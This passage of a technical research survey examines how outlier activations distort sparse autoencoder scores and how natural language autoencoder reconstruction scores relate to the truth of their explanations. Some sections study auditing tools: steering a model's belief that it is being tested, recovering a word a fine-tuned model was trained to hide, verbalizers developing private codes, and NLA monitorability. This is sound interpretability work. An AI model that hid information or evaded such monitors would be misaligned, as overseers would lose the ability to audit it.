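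|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 178 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| 18 | 0.225 | 20.8 | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| 30 | 0.074 | 0.295 | 0.284 | 0.308 |

When scored on all tokens, the SAE at layer 7 looks worse than useless and the SAE at layer 30 looks excellent. Both scores are misleading because of outliers, which make up about 0.8 percent of the tokens. With the outliers filtered out, the two SAEs are about equally good.

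A content FVU of 178 means that the errors outside PC1 are 178 times the variance there. Nearly all of that error must come from the outliers, which were not in the SAE's training data. The SAE also reconstructed PC1 badly, so about half of the total error lies along PC1 and the factor $1/(1-w)$ no longer applies. That factor would have given a ratio of about 345, but the measured ratio was 175. It is only reliable for an SAE that learned to reconstruct the outliers.

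The scores of the GPT-2 SAEs depend heavily on whether they are computed on normalized or original activations. OpenAI's method subtracts the mean of each activation's coordinates and rescales the result to length 1 before encoding. For the same dictionary, the ratio of content to total FVU was 1.03 on the normalized activations and 10.9 on the original ones. Both ratios are correct, and they differ because normalization removes the extra weight of tokens with massive activations.

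*ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains a single SAE on activations from many layers, normalizes each token in a similar way. It subtracts the mean of the token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and keeps both numbers to restore the original scale later. Its training loss then divides each token's error by the token's squared length. This division changes little, because the normalization already weights tokens equally by giving each one a squared length of almost exactly $d$, the number of coordinates.

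SAEs for image models have the same problem. On the patches of DINOv2-base, total FVU was 0.013 but content FVU was 0.343, and bypass lowered content FVU only to 0.333. On the version with registers, total FVU was 0.428 and content FVU was 0.441. A reader comparing only total scores would think the registers had made the activations over 30 times harder to reconstruct.

### A large constant mean

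An outlier dimension that is about equally large on every token doesn't artificially lower FVU in this way. In principle, an SAE can represent it with its learned offset, but training can end before the offset reaches the right value.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) investigates why the same SAE recipe gives almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72 percent dead features on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. A dead feature never activates on any input, so it takes up space in the dictionary without explaining anything.

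At the start of training the offset is zero. The score of a feature with encoder direction $w_i$ then splits into a part from the mean activation $\mu$ and a part that varies with the input:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The term $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds about 10 to a feature's pre-activation, so the feature is active on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the feature is never active.

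Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the list of the coordinates' standard deviations. If the encoder directions are random and the varying part is roughly Gaussian, the share of features whose score is negative on all of 100,000 test inputs is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. Under TopK a feature also has to be among the $k$ highest on at least one input. With 64 active features out of 8,192, the share that fails to do so is about $\Phi(2.42 - 4.26/\gamma)$.

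According to the formulas, 39 percent of features have permanently negative scores and 98 percent are dead under TopK when $\gamma = 15$. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and 98 percent of the features in its SAE were dead before training began.

They tested the prediction on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features at the start was 0.89 under TopK and 0.82 for permanently negative scores. They rescaled each token before computing $\gamma$, because a few tokens with very high norms inflate the standard deviations and make the problem look milder than it is. In the image model DINOv3-7B, the correlation had the wrong sign without this step.

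Dead features can revive during training, but slowly. Updates to the encoder weights grow with the size of the input and updates to the offset don't, so the features learn to rebuild the mean long before the offset does, leaving little error to move the offset. In artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of features were still dead after 2 million steps. In AlphaFold3 and two other real models, the offset had moved less than 0.3 percent of the way to the mean after 100,000 steps. A common remedy, an extra loss that trains dead features on the remaining error, helped at moderate $\gamma$, but at least 75 percent of features stayed dead in the worst cases.

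Starting the offset at the centre of the activations, which Simon and colleagues call mean-centring, largely removes the problem. It cut the share of features dead at the start from 98 to under 5 percent in AlphaFold3 and from 83 percent to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3. With 8,192 features, the SAE for ESM3 also captured more of the 187 known biological concepts, 127 with centring compared with 73 without it. A centred SAE with only 2,048 features captured 100.

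Massive activations can undermine centring because they shift the mean. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55 percent of features were dead without centring. Initialising the offset at the mean raised that to 89 percent, while initialising it at the geometric median reduced it to zero. The two initialisations gave similar results in 15 of the 19 models.

Centring also can't fix activations that vary in only a few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of the 4,096 principal components hold 99 percent of the variance, and 73 percent of features were still dead at the start of training after centring. Whitening reduced the share of dead features to zero.

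According to OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations*, part of the saev documentation, an outlier disrupted SAE training on Bird-MAE, a model trained on birdsong. About 80 percent of the SAE's features were dead from the start. A histogram of 300,000 activation vectors showed that coordinate 296 of 1,024 was between 2,550 and 4,625 on every vector, while the other coordinates mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The MLP in the model's first layer wrote this value, which then stayed in the residual stream to the end.

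Recording the activations after LayerNorm worked because the model had learned a gain close to zero for that coordinate, so little of the large value reaches its later layers. Centring would probably have worked too, since the value is large on every token, and the SAE would still have described the raw residual stream. The documentation doesn't include this test.

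## What the scores say about text explanations of activations

A single high-norm activation can't distort an NLA's score the way it can distort an SAE's, because the usual recipe rescales every activation to the same norm before scoring. The score then depends only on direction. How much we can learn about the text from the score depends on the baseline and on how many of the text's claims the reconstructor relies on.

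### Why NLAs leave length out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered the outlier problem in Gemma-3-27B, the model with the largest maximum in the survey of 24 open models. A few of its activations are much longer than the rest, and the reconstruction errors had a heavy tail. They first rewarded the verbalizer for reducing the logarithm of the error, so that an increase in error from 100 to 10,000 lowered the reward by the same amount as an increase from 1 to 100. They now rescale all activations before computing errors, so the logarithm is no longer needed for this. In informal experiments, dropping it slowed training and slightly lowered some test scores, but the explanations were much better written at the same FVE.

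Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write out the reward that results from rescaling:

$$N(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}, \qquad \text{reward} = -\frac{1}{d}\,\|N(x) - N(\hat{x})\|^2 = -2\,(1 - \cos(x, \hat{x})).$$

This is the length-and-angle formula with the norm ratio fixed at 1. The reward is 0 when the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original activation, −2 when it is at right angles and −4 when it points the opposite way.

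No token can have an error above 4, which limits how much an outlier can lower the score. If one token in 128 went from a perfect reconstruction to the worst possible one, the average error would rise by 0.03, and with a typical baseline variance of 0.78, FVE would fall by 4 percentage points. By contrast, a similar share of tokens accounted for nearly all the variance of the raw activations at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B.

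Bazzani and Mossing take the same precaution when they average activations over a window of up to 256 tokens, so that one explanation can cover a longer stretch of text. They rescale each activation to length 1 before averaging. Otherwise, an activation 100 times longer than its neighbours would supply most of the average of a 16-token window. Another of their extensions gives the verbalizer a weighted sum of earlier activations. Length seems to affect this sum, because their formula normalizes the vectors that set the weights but not the ones it adds up. If the first token's activation were 100 times longer than the others, it could contribute as much with a weight of 1 percent as an ordinary activation would with all the weight. They don't test whether this happens.

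Rescaling means the text can't describe an activation's length. The verbalizer also receives the activation at a fixed length, which for the open models is roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer. Two activations that point the same way, one of length 25 and the other of length 3,000, therefore give the verbalizer the same input.

Rescaling also leaves the verbalizer almost no incentive to describe what is particular about a high-norm token. The activation at the first token of a passage in LLaMA2-7B has a norm of about 3,044, while its ordinary coordinates alone have a norm of about 25. A reconstruction that got the massive activations right and left out everything else would have an error of about (25/3,044)², or 0.00007. Mentioning that the word was "Summer" could therefore reduce the error by at most 0.00007, which is about 3,000 times smaller than the average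 error of 0.2 for an NLA with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Training would hardly ever teach the verbalizer to mention it.

ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* specifies "no activation normalization" for an NLA trained on layer 42 of a hybrid model, and reports that FVE on held-out text rose from 53 to about 78 percent over 800 steps of reinforcement learning. However, the published numbers suggest that the training loss used rescaled vectors anyway. In most rows of the training log, the size of the reward divided by 1 − FVE is close to 0.45. That should be the error of always predicting the mean, which for rescaled vectors has to lie between 0 and 1. Raw activations would probably give a much larger number if any of them were outliers. The setting may only describe how the release stores its activations, since at least one public NLA dataset, for Qwen3-8B,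 stores raw vectors and leaves the rescaling to the training code. The release includes no results for high-norm tokens, so it doesn't show what happens when an NLA has to reproduce length.

### Putting the length back by hand

A reconstruction without a meaningful length can't go straight back into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore borrow the length of the original activation. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with the word "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, reconstructed both versions, and called the difference between the reconstructions $\Delta$. They then changed the activation in one of two ways:

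$$\text{steering: } x \rightarrow x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \text{patching: } x \rightarrow \|x\|\,\frac{\hat{x}_{\text{edit}}}{\|\hat{x}_{\text{edit}}\|}.$$

Steering with $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more eliminated "rabbit". The model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some completions were garbled. Patching had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

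In both formulas, $\|x\|$ comes from the original activation, so a successful edit doesn't show that the NLA captures length. The same error in direction also produces a larger change when the original activation is longer. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the patched vector differs from the original by about 32 percent of the original's length. That is a change of 8 for an ordinary LLaMA2-7B token of length 25, but about 960 for a first token of length 3,044. The larger change is nearly forty times the length of an ordinary activation, and many attention heads depend on the exact direction of that first token. Patching a high-norm token could therefore do great damage even if the explanation were good.

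Some experiments use one reference length for all tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from the belief that it was being tested, using vectors scaled to the average activation length at the middle layer. Bazzani and Mossing use the median length. If one token in 128 had an activation 100 times longer than the rest, the average would be 1.8 times the ordinary length, so a nominal strength of 0.1 would effectively be 0.18 on most tokens.

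### The same cosine similarity, a different FVE

Once every vector has the same length, FVE depends on only two numbers. One is the cosine similarity, and the other is the baseline variance $V$, the average squared distance of the rescaled activations from their mean:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{2(1 - \cos)}{V}, \qquad V = 1 - c.$$

Here $c$ is the average cosine similarity between two random activations, as in the calculation of the score one stored vector can reach. The more alike the activations are, the smaller $V$ is and the more a given error lowers the score.

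AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* reproduces the recipe on a small model and gives $V$ as 0.78. A cosine similarity of 0.75 means an error of 0.5, so the FVE is 1 − 0.5/0.78 = 0.36, close to the 0.353 reported for the recommended version. The table shows the FVE that the same cosine similarities would give with other baselines. The middle row is roughly the value implied by ceselder's training log.

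| Baseline variance | FVE at cosine 0.75 | FVE at cosine 0.90 | FVE at cosine 0.95 | Cosine needed for an FVE of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | −1.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

An outlier dimension that is large on every token shrinks $V$, which moves a model towards the bottom row. Rescaling doesn't remove this effect. ceselder similarly warns that FVE is not comparable between base models because each has its own baseline.

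AlexWortega makes that kind of comparison between the Qwen3-1.7B replication and the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for Qwen2.5-7B. The page lists the released NLA at about 0.375 and concludes that a model a quarter of the size comes very close. But the release page (kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*) gives 0.752 for the same NLA, measured on its training mixture of chats and web text. The two pages use different labels, "FVE_meannorm" and "fve_nrm". The release page doesn't define its label, AlexWortega doesn't say where 0.375 comes from, and neither page explains the gap.

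Other evidence favours the higher figure. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and two other models and reached an FVE of about 0.75 during training, using the variance of rescaled activations as the baseline. Another rerun on Qwen2.5-7B used a fifth of the documents and reached 0.70. If 0.75 is right, the small model's NLA is well behind.

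The choice of texts for the baseline matters too. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether an NLA trained on one model still works on fine-tuned versions of it. They computed the mean and variance once, on the original model with neutral prompts, and used them for every version so that the scores would be comparable. The NLA worked well on most lightly fine-tuned models, but on Llama-3.3-70B its FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for prompts related to the fine-tuning. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation, again after rescaling, so this measure would not detect fine-tuning that changed only the lengths of the activations.

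### When a constant vector does better

FVE already compares the NLA's reconstruction with a constant vector, but that vector is usually the mean activation over varied text. One test instead used similar texts, about 900 competition maths problems. Researchers ran them through Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the target models of the released NLAs. Each prompt gave ten worked examples, stated the problem five times and asked for an immediate answer. The researchers then took the activation at the last token before the answer and compared the NLA's reconstruction of it with a single fixed vector, the mean activation for such problems rescaled to the standard length.

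The fixed vector usually beat the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Among the 123 easiest problems, Qwen answered 39 correctly, and only 10 of those 39 reconstructions were closer to the true activation than the fixed vector was. (The rescaled mean is, if anything, a little easier to beat than the plain mean that FVE uses, because averaging different directions gives a shorter vector with a smaller squared error.)

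This is compatible with an FVE of 0.75 on web text, because activations at the same position of nearly identical prompts are very similar. Suppose their average pairwise cosine similarity is 0.92, so that $V$ is 0.08. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original activation would have an error of 0.1 and an FVE of −0.25. With a web-text baseline of 0.78, the same reconstruction would have an FVE of 0.87.

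Much of Qwen's error turned out to be the same for every problem. The reconstructions were off in one shared direction, which can be corrected by replacing their mean with the mean of the true activations:

$$\hat{x}_i' = \mathrm{unit}\big(\hat{x}_i - \mathrm{mean}(\hat{x}) + \mathrm{mean}(x)\big),$$

where all the vectors have length 1 and "unit" rescales the result to length 1. After this correction, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions beat the fixed vector. Computing the means on only half of the problems made little difference. A more ambitious correction, which searched for the best possible shift, did far worse on problems outside the fit than no correction at all, since 122 examples are too few to fit thousands of coordinates.

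The correction shows that the explanations carried information about which problem the model was working on, but they carried almost none about the numbers in it. When the researchers varied the key number in a problem, the reconstructions did not distinguish the versions, and correcting the mean can't add information missing from the text.

A shared error of this kind may also help explain why steering worked better than patching in the poem. Steering uses the difference between two reconstructions, which cancels any error they share, whereas patching puts the whole error into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as the planning being spread over several tokens or layers.

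Another useful baseline is text written for a different activation. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* compares reconstructions from the right explanation with those from shuffled ones. It argues that any reconstructor that has learned the rough geometry of a layer will beat a random vector, so only the gap to the shuffled text shows that an explanation is about this particular input. It also measures how often the true activation is among the ten closest to the reconstruction, out of 500 from the same layer. An error shared by all 500 comparisons affects the ranking if it favours some of them, so ranking works best after the correction for the mean.

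### Which tokens are hard to rebuild

Some tokens are consistently harder to reconstruct than others. One experiment tested the Gemma 3 12B NLA on 20,000 random tokens of ordinary text and 20,000 from chats. Error was high for whitespace and punctuation and low for whole words, probably because a word narrows down what the model is processing. A token such as "rhythmic" nearly always comes with the idea of rhythm, but a space can occur in any context. AlexWortega's sample outputs fit this pattern, though there are only a handful of them. The cosine similarity was 0.60 for "The capital of France is Paris." and 0.80 for a sentence that breaks off after the word "suggests".

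Norm can't explain the difference, since the NLA receives every activation at the same norm. The hard tokens are also unlikely to be massive-activation tokens, although punctuation does carry massive activations in several models. The activations of high-norm tokens all point in nearly the same direction, so in LLaMA2-7B a verbalizer that wrote the same phrase for every one of them would have an error of only about 0.003. High-norm tokens should therefore be the easiest for an NLA that was trained on enough of them.

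It is less clear whether released NLAs were trained on enough high-norm tokens, and published tests don't report reconstruction errors for start markers or other high-norm tokens. For the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from contexts of more than about 500 tokens, which would leave out the start of a text. If so, the verbalizer was never trained on first tokens. A good score on a first token would mostly reflect the constant direction, and a bad one would be little evidence about the NLA's quality on other tokens.

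Template tokens, which mark the parts of a chat, are a related case. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of three words, as in "king − man + woman", and checked whether the explanation of the result included the fourth word of the analogy. It did 80 to 87 percent of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. When they came from the template token that gives the speaker's role, the explanations never included any of the four words in any model.

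Yet template tokens were among the most informative in an experiment that verbalized differences between two models. Each difference was the activation of a version trained to hide a secret word minus the original model's activation at the same token of the same prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, the explanations named the secret word most often at the system prompt's template tokens, which come before any user text. Subtraction removes whatever the two activations share, which would include most of a massive activation. Rescaling then enlarges the small remainder that the NLA could otherwise ignore. The method might also work for single high-norm tokens if someone first subtracted the average activation of other high-norm tokens, but an NLA's ordinary training doesn't prepare it for such vectors. After further training on differences, explanations for unseen versions of Qwen2.5-7B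 named the right word 35.8 percent of the time, up from 9.2 percent. Because of the rescaling, the text can't show whether the original difference was large or tiny.

### A good score and a true explanation

An explanation can earn a good score without being true, as Šekrst and Geld argue, and experiments now show how often this happens. Lek and colleagues split the explanations of the four released NLAs into single claims and had a language model check each claim against the source text. They also had a language model, given only the explanation, choose the real continuation of the text from ten candidates.

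| Target model | Continuation chosen correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The explanations are thus very informative about the text as a whole and mostly wrong in detail. In one example, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation said that the text was giving someone's real name but offered three invented ones. (The check covers only the source text, so some unsupported claims could still be true of the model's internal processing.)

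In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, an index combining unsupported claims and bad writing rose with reconstruction quality, measured by FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used Claude models and a different judge, had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Given those differences, the findings needn't conflict, but neither suggests that claims become more reliable as FVE rises.

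Comparisons between NLAs also suggest that a higher FVE doesn't mean better explanations. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of five tests of how informative the explanations were. In another experiment, researchers started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from deliberately false summaries of the text. In the end, 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible, yet its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from honest summaries. The share of plausible claims from the NLA that started from honest summaries also fell, from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end.

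Part of the reason seems to be that the score depends mostly on a small part of the explanation. Explanations from open NLAs usually have three short paragraphs, on the kind of document, the surrounding passage and the final token. In Gemma 3 12B, deleting the last paragraph worsened the reconstruction far more than deleting the other two together. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67. Readers who have the text need that paragraph least, because they already know what the final token is.

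The same thing happened during training in AlexWortega's runs. The standard reward raised FVE from 0.353 to 0.40, the highest value in the comparison, while the explanations collapsed into a fixed template. AlexWortega attributes the gain to the reconstructor memorizing the template, but that can't be the whole explanation, because identical text for every activation would give identical reconstructions and an FVE of at most 0. Whatever varied within the template, such as a quoted word, must have carried the information. Adding a reward for matching the right activation better than others in the batch avoided the collapse, with a slightly lower FVE of 0.382.

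The reward also fails to credit some informative explanations. Lek and colleagues point out that the best possible reconstruction from a text depends only on the average direction of the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the expected reward is no higher than without any explanation. They propose a reconstructor that instead models the whole range of activations that fit a text. In their experiments, it kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims.

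To see which claims in an explanation the reconstruction depends on, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted them one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the trend was too noisy to test any individual claim. They put more weight on general themes than on specific details, and on claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, because both were more often true.

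Dingeto tested the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, which had a seemingly good floor-corrected cosine of 0.84, by replacing specific claims in its explanations with false ones. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2 percent mattered to the reconstruction by the middle of three thresholds, and 4.2 percent by the most lenient. These are lower bounds, because the same method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score depends on the overall gist. In small artificial tests, Dingeto also found verbalizers and reconstructors that had developed private codes, in which a false phrase helped the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer but not one trained independently.

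Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor could be used to choose between competing explanations of an activation. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own explanation above those from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it chose correctly only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The test also assumes that the NLA's own explanation is true, which is doubtful given the error rates above. Paraphrasing the explanations with another model made little difference, so private codes don't seem to be the problem in this NLA.

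Training can directly reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase that rewarded claims a language model could verify and penalized claims it could refute. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected. Applying the reward throughout training made the explanations vague and hedged. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check against the text, and auditors usually care most about claims that can't be checked that way.

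For those claims, changing the model's behaviour is a better test than reconstruction, if there is a control. In the maths experiment, researchers picked 65 of Gemma-3-27B's wrong answers whose explanations seemed to mention a mistake, edited the mistake out of each explanation and steered with the difference. This corrected 11 answers. Steering with the vector from a different problem corrected 10, so almost any vector applied at that point seems to have worked about as well as the right one.

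### Reading a score alongside an explanation

A reconstruction can be wrong in direction, in length, or in both. An NLA's score measures only direction. Length also matters when a tool rebuilds raw activations, as most SAEs do, or when someone puts an NLA's reconstruction back into the model. If they rescale the reconstruction to the original activation's length, the lengths are guaranteed to match, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

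In the table, a direction is right if its cosine similarity is well above the scores that a constant vector and mismatched texts get on similar tokens and prompts. On a high-norm token, a cosine similarity of 0.99 may not be enough, because these baselines may score nearly as high.

| Direction | Length | What a reader may conclude about the explanation | Checks to make first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | It contains enough to pick out this activation from the others tested. Its general theme is probably sound, but single claims may be false. | Compare with the mean activation for similar prompts and with shuffled explanations. For raw activations, look at content FVU. Then check claims against the text, and change the important ones to see whether the reconstruction moves. |
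| Right | Wrong | The same as above. A very low or negative FVE is no reason to reject the text, but the reconstruction is unsafe to put back into the model as it stands. | Find the norm ratio and whether the token is a high-norm one. Recompute the error after rescaling both vectors to the same length. |
| Wrong | Right | The text leaves out much of the activation, or the reconstructor misread it. Individual claims may still be true, and a true but vague sentence would also score badly. | Correct for an error shared by all the reconstructions. Check that the layer, the type of token and the kind of text match the tool's training, and draw several explanations of the same activation. |
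| Wrong | Wrong | The score gives no support to the explanation. Any use of it has to rest on other evidence, such as a steering experiment with a control. | Make the checks for both kinds of error, starting with whether the tool's training excluded tokens like this one. |
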